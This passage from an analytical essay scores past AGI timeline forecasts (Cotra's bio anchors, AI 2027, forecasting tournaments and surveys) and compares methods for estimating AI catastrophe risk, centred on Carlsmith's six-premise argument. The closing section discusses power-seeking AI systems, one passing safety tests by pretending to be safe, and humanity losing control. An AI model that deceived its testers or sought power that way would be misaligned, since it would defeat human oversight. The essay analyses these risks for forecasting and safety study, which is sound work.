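The strongest evidence in favour of base rates comes from questions that stayed open for an average of 102 days, about one-seventieth of the span of a twenty-year forecast. Even over such short periods, forecasts were much more accurate when they were made closer to the date the answer was known. In the tournament's second year, the Good Judgment Project put the top 2% of its first-year forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into teams of their own. Mellers and colleagues report that, on questions open for at least a month, the superforecasters' average score was 0.25 for forecasts made in the first week and 0.07 for forecasts made in the last (lower scores are more accurate).

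Researchers study short-term questions because they need outcomes to score. An experiment on twenty-year forecasts that began today would have no results until the 2040s, and it would need many questions whose answers didn't all depend on the same wars, recessions and policies. Researchers can avoid the delay by scoring old forecasts, but the forecasters often didn't say precisely what they expected or how confident they were, and calibration can't be checked without stated probabilities. Even companies planning to launch a product rarely, if ever, work out a full probability distribution for its adoption, according to *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series for new durable products* (Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva, 2014).

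Project managers and tournament forecasters also have records of close precedents, which someone forecasting a new technology lacks. A planner can look up 172 finished roads, and a forecaster asked about a fatal clash at sea has a count of earlier clashes. Cost trends exist only for technologies that people already make and sell. For something that nobody has built, the forecaster has to use a looser class, such as Davidson's set of ambitious research projects, and no test has shown how much accuracy is lost as the past cases become less similar to the one being forecast.

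Some of the findings probably still apply to long-range forecasts. Looking for more than one comparison is worthwhile, because forecasts were more accurate in the conflict study when the expert could recall at least two similar cases, and in the electronics study when the forecaster averaged several products. The danger of multiplying uncertain estimates follows from arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on the time horizon. But we can't infer from a 10% improvement on three-month questions about politics how much a base rate would improve a forecast for 2050, or whether it would improve it at all.

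Forecasters can at least score the parts of a long forecast that resolve early. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked a panel of experts what research on AI forecasting should come first, and the panel gave high priority to checking partly resolved forecasts. Chained forecasts suit this because their first steps resolve before the last. The battery's developers could know within two years whether the cell survives enough charging cycles. One result would be little evidence for or against their 80% estimate for that step, but results from thirty batteries would begin to show whether such estimates are too high. They would not show whether the developers can predict well what regulators and lorry makers will do eight years later.

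## Forecasts of when AGI will arrive

The best-known AGI forecasts include growth rates, benchmark scores and revenues for the years up to 2026, so we can compare those with what happened, even though it is too early to score a forecast of AGI in 2050. Most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The main exception is the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI improved faster during the first year than it did in reality.

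### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, combined analogies with trend extrapolation to estimate when someone could afford to train an AI that could transform the economy. Her median estimate was in the early 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, calls her report the landmark AI forecast of the early 2020s.

Cotra used the analogies to estimate how much computation training would take. One anchor was the human brain, because an AI as capable as a person might need about as much computing power. She also varied how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years, because longer horizons make training take more computation. Another anchor was all the computation animal brains have carried out over the course of evolution, which eventually produced the human brain. She then took a weighted average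 of the estimates from all the anchors.

The extrapolation supplies the date. Cotra multiplied the growth rates of three things: spending on computing, computing per dollar, and algorithmic efficiency, which rises when researchers find ways to get the same performance from less computing. The product is the growth rate of "effective compute". If the target is D factors of ten away and effective compute grows g-fold each year, then

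years to target = D / log₁₀(g)

Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations, and Cotra's model estimated that AGI would take roughly twelve orders of magnitude more. Her growth rates multiply to about 3.6 times a year, or 0.556 orders of magnitude, which would close the gap in 22 years. According to Astral Codex Ten, the real figure was 10.7 times a year, which would close it in 12.

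| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Growth in actual computing | Growth in effective compute | Years to cross twelve factors of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× (Cotra) | 2.8× | 3.6× | 22 |
| 1.7× (image classifiers) | 2.8× | 4.7× | 18 |
| 3.0× (measured) | 2.8× | 8.3× | 13 |
| 3.0× (measured) | 3.6× (measured) | 10.7× | 12 |

The table simplifies her model. It gives 2042, 22 years from 2020. Her median is much later because she considered a wide range of requirements and expected spending to grow more slowly later on. But the table does show that algorithmic efficiency mattered most, since correcting it alone removes about nine of the ten years.

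Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image classifiers by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six well-known classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computing each one needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 model. The requirement halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement each year. Cotra suspected that this was too fast for a transformative AI, because researchers can aim directly at an image benchmark but not at a system nobody has built, so she lowered the yearly improvement to about 1.3-fold. The classifier rate was already too pessimistic, and her adjustment, though reasonable on its face, accounts for almost half of the resulting error.

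The retrospective's explanation is that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the savings. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019. Cotra had warned that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent the least time on this part of the model.

### Checking the corrected growth rates

The measured rates come from a report card by John Crox (2025), who used Epoch AI data to check Davidson's 2023 model. This model is separate from Davidson's earlier calculation from the number of years without AGI. It extends Cotra's model by letting AI speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

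The exact rates depend on which version one uses. Davidson's original interactive model had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch's trend data can give about 12-fold a year, if computing for the largest models grows four- to fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Growing by twelve factors of ten would take about 30 years at the first rate and 11 at the second. The size of the error is uncertain, but Cotra's and Davidson's growth rates were both much too low.

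Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 once Crox has put in Epoch's numbers, but Epoch's growth rates account for only roughly half of the shift. By themselves, they moved the model's date for automating the whole economy from about 2040 to late 2034. The rest depends on Crox's judgment, which nobody has confirmed, that AI systems of 2024 could already automate around 2.5% of AI research tasks. He thought the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 10%. Based on the 2.5% estimate, he cut the computing needed for full automation from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³².

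The same caution applies to Cotra's anchors. Critics found them the strangest part of her report, but the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out, and keeping only the anchor based on a human brain that plans hours or days ahead would hardly change the forecast. At her growth rate, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by less than two years. Growth has been faster since 2020, so AI companies are reaching any given target sooner, but we can't infer from this that 10³⁵ operations are enough for AGI.

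Cotra's stated uncertainty was also too narrow. She gave less than a 10% chance to AGI arriving as early as today's median forecasts. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had pointed out that the model used single values for inputs such as algorithmic efficiency when it should have used distributions. If Cotra had let the algorithmic efficiency rate range from 1.2 to 3, the model would have given much more weight to early dates.

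### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach. According to the retrospective, he distrusted the anchors and expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Nobody could have built an aeroplane in 1900 by spending more on existing methods, but by 1920 people knew how. He also argued that if deep learning would not produce AGI until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better before then.

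On this view, AGI comes early if either deep learning works sooner than Cotra thought or someone invents a replacement for it. Astral Codex Ten credits him with being right about the direction, since deep learning did improve sooner than she expected, though no replacement has appeared. AI systems that reason at length before answering, which arrived in 2024, changed the trend in METR's time horizons but didn't overturn the methods behind them.

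I think Yudkowsky's argument was a good reason to move Cotra's median earlier, but it didn't show how much earlier. He also listed only surprises that would bring AGI forward, though wars, regulation and electricity shortages could delay it. Cotra's report was wrong by a decade or two, but because she wrote down each input, other people could find the mistake and correct it.

### How AI 2027 got its dates

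The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of its contributors, outlines the scenario. AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research substantially. AI passes the human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028.

The crucial date is March 2027, when the leading company in the story has a "superhuman coder". The project's timelines model forecast this milestone by extending METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. For the later milestones, the forecasters estimated how long the remaining research would take humans, then how much AI would speed it up. As a hypothetical example, a stage that would take human researchers three years would take four months if AI made research nine times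 as fast.

The scenario's date of March 2027 was an early outcome in the model, whose median was December 2028. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, had a personal median of 2030, partly because he expected the model to have left things out. Because a story has to give one date for each event, many readers mistook the scenario's dates for its authors' central forecast.

Extending the METR trend is harder than it looks because forecasters disagree about its shape. Suppose AI can do one-hour tasks today, the length doubles every four months, and replacing programmers requires AI that can do tasks taking a working year, or 2,000 hours. That is 11 doublings, or 44 months. Some forecasters expect each doubling to come faster than the last, because skills that help with month-long projects may also help with year-long ones. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the total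 is

4 × (1 − 0.9¹¹)/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 27 months

In this version the sum cannot exceed 40 months, however long the required task is. Raising the requirement tenfold, to ten working years, adds 13 months to the steady forecast but only about four to the accelerating one. The choice of curve can therefore affect the forecast more than the measurements do. The project's members have since called uncertainty about the curve a major weakness of the method, along with the difficulty of saying what task length would be enough.

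The published graph also contained a mistake. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that METR's measurements were moving at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model, in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph. Someone checking the forecast against the graph would therefore have concluded that AI was well behind schedule, even though it was on time according to the model.

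The project's next model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor had. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. In 2025 METR had run a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer to finish tasks when allowed to use AI tools.

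### Grading the scenario

In early 2026, the forecasters behind AI 2027 graded their predictions for 2025. For each measure, they compared the actual pace of progress with the pace in the scenario, and the average was about 65%. At that pace, progress that takes 12 months in the scenario would take about 18 in reality.

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
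| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The SWE-bench forecast was less accurate than it looks, because the best score was already 72% when the forecast began. The score then rose by 2.5 percentage points instead of the predicted 13.

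They judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on schedule. The story has AI assistants that can order a burrito but don't catch on with the public, while coding agents begin to change programmers' work, and both happened. Descriptions like these are easier to satisfy than numerical predictions, since "impressive but unreliable" would fit many possible versions of 2025. They admit that some of their predictions were easy or already true when they wrote them.

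The forecasters graded themselves, which is always a reason for suspicion, but they chose a less flattering summary than they could have. Averaging all 15 numerical predictions individually would have given 75%. They averaged by category instead, because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which they thought a less direct sign of progress than what the systems could do.

If everything continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. An expected slowdown in the growth of computing and staff moved the forecast to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

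Their forecasts then moved earlier again. By the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had moved his median for the "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI counts as an Automated Coder if a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In a later regrading, with some of the old predictions removed and new ones added, actual progress was at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. In November 2026, Lifland said his median for an AI that can take over AI research had moved from about 2030 to 2027.

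### The evidence for the latest change

The November change came mostly from METR's investigation of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the investigation took 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark progress had sped up to 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and was confident that the company had not achieved this by scaling up training faster.

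This surprised people who already expected rapid progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that Kokotajlo had given about a 4% chance to the acceleration that followed. On this measure, AI's contribution to its own development was about five months ahead of *AI 2027*, even though most of the scenario's predictions for 2025 had been too fast.

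Outsiders can't fully check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Some of the unredacted evidence is weak. In informal polls, employees with access to the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but the company's models were not improving nearly that fast. The study also covers only one company over one year.

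In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that forecasters are relying on the wrong kind of data. He makes the common objection that benchmarks are tidier than real work, and supports it by comparing the METR trend and *AI 2027* with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that the length of real tasks OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either forecast implied, and that the gap was widening.

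Both findings could be correct. Anthropic's models may be improving faster on benchmarks while OpenAI's remain unreliable on long research projects, and companies delay releasing their newest models. But the forecasts for 2027 depend on benchmark progress carrying over into whole research projects. Those forecasts should move later if Naam's gap keeps growing through the first half of 2027, but his objection will be much weaker if the gap closes.

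### The 2022 tournament

*AI 2027* gives one small group's unusually detailed view, while the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament lets us compare larger groups of forecasters. The tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts, and by 2025 its organisers could score 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI results that happened.

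| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, these probabilities give Brier scores of 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts. The experts were less wrong, but both groups did much worse than a forecast of 50%, which would have scored 0.25. All four results depend on the same improvement in language models, so they are closer to one large miss than to four separate ones.

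Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate, nuclear weapons and biological weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat either a simple algorithm that continued the current trend or one that assumed nothing would change. Taking the group's median forecast improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to show that it was better than continuing the trend.

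This supports trend extrapolation in AI less than it seems to. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. Assuming no change would have forecast the AI benchmarks very badly. A fairer test would score the trend rule on the AI questions alone, but there are only a few of them, so even that would be weak evidence.

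### The 2025 forecasting survey

In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people predicted what AI would do by the end of 2025. Most found the survey through the site's newsletter or its posts on X. Half of them expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so they were far from typical of the public. Epoch AI compared the survey's median forecasts with what happened.

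| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
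| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

(The starting scores for RE-Bench, SWE-bench and FrontierMath include OpenAI's o3 model, whose results appeared around the time the survey opened.)

The forecasters predicted benchmark results well, missing two by very little and overestimating only one. They were much less accurate about effects outside the laboratory. Revenue was nearly twice what they expected, and public concern hardly changed, though they had expected a larger shift.

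People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. We therefore couldn't determine from one year of benchmark results which group was right about AGI. Two forecasters can agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about how much high scores matter.

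### Todd's scoring

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored his own forecasts and other people's in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026). He concludes that over the previous 18 months superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. His rule of thumb is that events the leaders predicted within six months took between six and 18 months.

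Todd had joined LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most panellists thought that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to succeed at three-hour software tasks 80% of the time, and it reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

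The biggest misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations. Mathematicians haven't finished checking it, which could take years, but Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. He had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

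Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and he has publicly argued that AGI could come by 2030, so he isn't a neutral judge. But he does include his own misses and predictions that favoured the sceptics. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. The slow economic adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe has so far been easier to predict than the technology.

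### Did reference classes cause the low forecasts?

Superforecasters usually start from base rates, and they gave some of the lowest forecasts for AI. Base rates may have misled them. A forecaster who compared the prospect of AI winning an Olympiad gold medal with earlier claims that machines would soon match human experts could easily have given it a 2% chance.

The tournament's results don't fit that explanation very well, because the people who made the low AI forecasts overestimated progress in other new technologies. A habit of expecting slow change should have made those forecasts too low as well. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but machines captured only 0.01 million. The experts were even more optimistic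 about both.

Written reasons would be better evidence, since they can show what a forecaster was thinking about. A few dozen people in the 2025 survey explained their answers, and Epoch AI describes what they wrote.

The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low, mainly because the benchmark looked hard and respondents thought companies might avoid publishing high scores, which would suggest their models were good at cyberattacks. Both are inside-view reasons, and many respondents hadn't extended the trend. People who doubted that AI would help non-experts make biological or chemical weapons also argued mostly from the details, such as how hard it would be to invent a truly new threat.

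Some respondents used something close to a reference class to forecast scores on SWE-bench. They argued that scores on earlier benchmarks had usually risen sharply once they began to climb, and this led them to predict nearly 90%, which was too high.

Revenue is the clearest example of past growth leading to a forecast that was too low. Many respondents assumed that revenue would keep doubling or tripling each year. The survey also gave them an old figure for OpenAI, which put the starting point at $4.7 billion when it was really about $6.4 billion. But tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19 billion, which is too low because revenue grew about 4.8-fold. These respondents extrapolated the trend at too low a rate, the same kind of mistake Cotra made with algorithms.

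Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old and new trends. This is a version of the outside view, because periods of fast progress often end and it is usually sensible to expect some return to the average. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow, a mistake that doesn't depend on using a reference class. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the equivalent rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%.

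Reference classes accompanied some of the low forecasts, but the written reasons don't show that they were the main cause of those forecasts. The evidence is limited because the people who explained themselves were a small, self-selected part of a group that expected fast progress, and none of the tournament's superforecasters are known to be among them. We have the superforecasters' forecasts for the Olympiad but not the comparisons they made.

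The choice of reference class could have mattered more than the decision to use one. Sarma and colleagues observed in 2026 that scores on leading AI benchmarks often reach the maximum within two years of release. They had the benefit of hindsight, but people could see signs of the pattern earlier. Two forecasters in 2022 could both have said they were taking the outside view and still disagreed about future scores on MATH and MMLU. One who used "popular AI benchmarks" as her reference class would probably have predicted high scores, while one who used "major intellectual achievements by machines" would have predicted low ones.

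### The range of forecasts in late 2026

Forecasts for AGI still range from next year to the middle of the century and beyond. Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions.

| Forecaster | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | An AI that can take over AI research | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | An AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
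| Anthropic, March 2025 | An AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | An AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every task | Median 2047 |
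| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 |

The LEAP figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The dates apply only if most of the panel's members agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the panel's median estimate of that chance was 80%. Counting the other 20% as "later or never" would push the overall median somewhat beyond 2050. The AI Futures Project's dates assume no deliberate slowdown, which would make AGI arrive later.

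Differences in definition can't explain the whole gap, because the project's top-expert AI and LEAP's AGI are both about cognitive work and both set a high standard. The project gives its version roughly even odds of arriving before 2028, while LEAP's median is more than twenty years later. The LEAP survey took place in April and May 2026, before the results in mathematics and METR's study of Anthropic, so some panellists have probably changed their forecasts since, but a shift of twenty years would be surprising.

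The AI researchers' answers are older still. Their median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The answers also depend heavily on wording. Sarma and colleagues report that asking about the same definition in a different way can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. The time companies need to adopt the technology can't explain the whole 69-year gap between "outperform people at every task" and "full automation of labour", so many respondents probably treated the questions as being about different things.

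Anthropic's forecast will be the first in the table to resolve. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the company's definition and explains why its author was sceptical. By November 2026, AI had produced results in mathematics that would once have seemed to meet the definition, but the definition requires the same level across most disciplines, including biology and engineering.

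Participants in the 2022 tournament also forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. Relying on one person's opinion is a strange way to define AGI, but it will make the forecasts easy to check in 2030.

Forecasters closer to the middle disagree mostly about 2027. Zvi puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research that year at under 50%, "but not so far under", and thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to such an AI existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slows development. His timeline is perhaps a year later than the AI Futures Project's and about two decades earlier than the median LEAP panellist's date for AGI.

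## Forecasts of AI catastrophe

Forecasters disagree even more about how dangerous advanced AI will be than about when it will arrive. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median domain expert gave about 3%. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) multiplied the probabilities of six premises and put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, which Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%. In *the extinction tournament*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says he had earlier put the chance of extinction from AI alone at 33%.

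A forecaster can get almost any estimate of the risk from either past cases or multi-step scenarios, so past cases don't always give the lower figure. For example, failed predictions of doom suggest that the risk is tiny, but what humans did to other large animals suggests that it is enormous.

### Failed predictions of doom

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* lists the ways people have expected industrial technology to destroy civilisation, including nuclear war, pollution, resource exhaustion, overpopulation and global warming. In the late nineteenth century, intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public took little notice. The first such fear to become popular came after the First World War, when commentators across the West thought that increasingly powerful weapons would end civilisation.

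None of these collapses has happened, so a forecaster who puts AI in the same class will give it a low probability. The figure depends on how many predictions she counts. After six failed predictions, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 12.5% chance of coming true, and after a hundred it gives about 1%. Nobody has compiled the list by a fixed rule. Palladium chose predictions that became popular, and a list that also included all the obscure ones would be much longer.

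The interwar case is the most useful. People correctly reasoned that weapons would become far more destructive, and some foresaw the bombing of cities. But they underestimated how much destruction a civilisation could survive. Someone forecasting an AI catastrophe could likewise be right about the technology and underestimate people's ability to cope with it.

But some of the predictions on the list haven't clearly failed, since nuclear weapons still exist and the climate is still warming. Warnings can also lead people to take precautions, so a prediction that didn't come true may have been right about what would have happened otherwise. Palladium accepts that people should judge each prediction's reasoning separately from the general pattern.

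Like Makrehchi's list of upheavals, the record can't include a prediction of extinction that came true. If a thousand civilisations each develop six dangerous technologies, and each technology has a 10% chance of wiping out its civilisation, about 531 civilisations will survive all six. If the chance is 50%, only about 16 will. In both cases, historians in every surviving civilisation will find that all six predictions of extinction were wrong.

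Philosophers still disagree about whether those historians should count their own survival as evidence. If they should, it favours the lower risk by 34 to 1, because survival was 34 times as likely at that level. The opposing argument is that they could never have observed anything else, so they learn nothing about the risk from having survived.

This problem applies only to extinction or something close to it. Many people would have survived the predicted famines and fuel shortages to report them, so the failure of those predictions is real evidence, though mainly about famine and fuel. Smaller disasters and near misses also leave witnesses, and they are a better guide to a technology's danger than humanity's survival so far.

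### Nuclear weapons

AI governance researchers often compare AI with nuclear technology. Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that do so in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. The usual justification in these works is that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, affect the balance of power and could do harm on a global scale.

As a forecast, the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons suggests that people can live for a long time with a technology capable of destroying them. Carlsmith says that in 1950 he would probably have predicted more proliferation and use of nuclear weapons by 2021 than occurred. He takes this as some evidence that people can hold back from a dangerous technology even when they have strong incentives to pursue it.

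Still, 81 years without another nuclear attack is a short record. If the risk had been 1% a year, there would have been a 44% chance of getting this far without one. If that risk continued, the chance of an attack by 2100 would be 52%. The nuclear age is also a single case, and researchers draw different lessons from different parts of it. Some study the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under international control, and conclude that rivals will reject any deal that locks in one country's lead. Others take the later Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model for AI.

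Hatz lists several differences between nuclear technology and AI. Inspectors can detect uranium more easily than software, private companies lead AI development, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger of AI. Carlsmith points out a difference that is more important for forecasts of catastrophe. The AI systems he worries about would work against the people trying to stop them, whereas nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but does not resist the cleanup. The nuclear record is therefore better evidence of whether governments can restrain one another than of whether people can control AI.

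Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even where the technologies differ, because it offers a vocabulary for thinking about deterrence, examples of failed policies, and precedents for ambitious proposals. That is a fair defence of using it in policy, but none of these uses produces a probability.

### A more capable species

The third comparison points to a much higher risk. Humans control the fate of chimpanzees, and the usual explanation is that we are more intelligent, since we aren't stronger. By this reasoning, people should be very careful about building something more intelligent than themselves. Some forecasters add that large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived.

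In the many extinctions that followed the arrival of a more intelligent species, the newcomer was always humans. Someone who counts a hundred extinct mammals therefore has only one example of such a species driving others to extinction, so she can't calculate how often a more intelligent arrival has that effect. The result also depends on which other species she counts, because rats and pigeons have done very well alongside people.

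Carlsmith calls the chimpanzee argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice. A human with no education or tools would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, which suggests that culture and technology explain much of our power.

The analogy between AI's power over humans and humans' power over chimpanzees is weakest on control, because chimpanzees had no influence over how humans evolved, whereas people decide how to train and test AI systems and what to connect them to. The analogy can't show whether those decisions will be good enough. It gives a reason to take the danger seriously, but it doesn't provide a base rate for estimating how likely a catastrophe is.

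### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith asked what would have to happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, rather than choosing past cases to compare it with. His argument is about systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power (such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. He calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

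| Premise, by 2070 | Probability, given the premises above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
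| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He uses "existential catastrophe" to mean an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, whether or not everyone dies.

The 65% for the first premise comes from his own forecast of AI progress, and he invites readers to substitute theirs. His main doubt about the second premise is that companies might do most of their work with collections of specialised tools that don't plan or understand power.

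He gives only 40% to the third premise because a system doesn't have to be safe in every imaginable situation, only in those it will meet. He expects tests to reveal many problems before deployment. A system could pass by pretending to be safe, but only if it cared about being deployed and nobody caught it. He gives the fourth premise a higher figure because he thinks some developers will be less careful than others and will put pressure on their competitors to keep up.

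People's ability to respond matters most for the fifth premise. A trillion dollars of damage is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less than all of humanity losing control. Carlsmith thinks that serious incidents could lead to product recalls, new laws or even international bans. But he thinks a world where AI had already done that much damage would be in serious trouble.

In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Faster progress in AI can't easily explain the whole change through the first two premises alone, because treating both as certain would bring the product only to 9.9%. Faster progress could also have affected the later premises, since the earlier these systems arrive, the more years are left before 2070 for something to go wrong.

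### How firm is the 5%?

Carlsmith discussed the multiple-stage fallacy and warned that his own 5% estimate might contain all three errors Yudkowsky described. He would add a percentage point or two to it because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false.

He also rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. He deliberately made these figures consistent with his original ones, so they aren't an independent check. He points out that shortening the list is also risky, because a single premise can hide several things that all have to happen.

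Two of his doubts came from the outside view. First, the argument seemed to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thinks such forecasts usually turn out to be wrong. Second, the people he talks to most about AI risk are his friends and colleagues, most of whom were already worried about it.

When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Small changes in the probabilities are enough to move the result this much. The geometric mean of his six probabilities is 61%. Lowering it to 46% would give a 1% risk, and raising it to 86% would give 40%.

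Other people's estimates varied much more, even though they used the same six premises. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reports in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3% when he put in his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's, and that on reflection he would say 4%. A group of superforecasters who reviewed the argument gave about 1%. Among the reviewers invited by Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, estimates ranged from less than 0.001% to more than 75%.

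The superforecasters' risk estimates depended heavily on the question. In other answers, they gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. These imply at least a 2.4% risk, more than twice their figure for Carlsmith's premises. The later deadline explains part of the difference, and some may come from catastrophes that don't follow his six steps.

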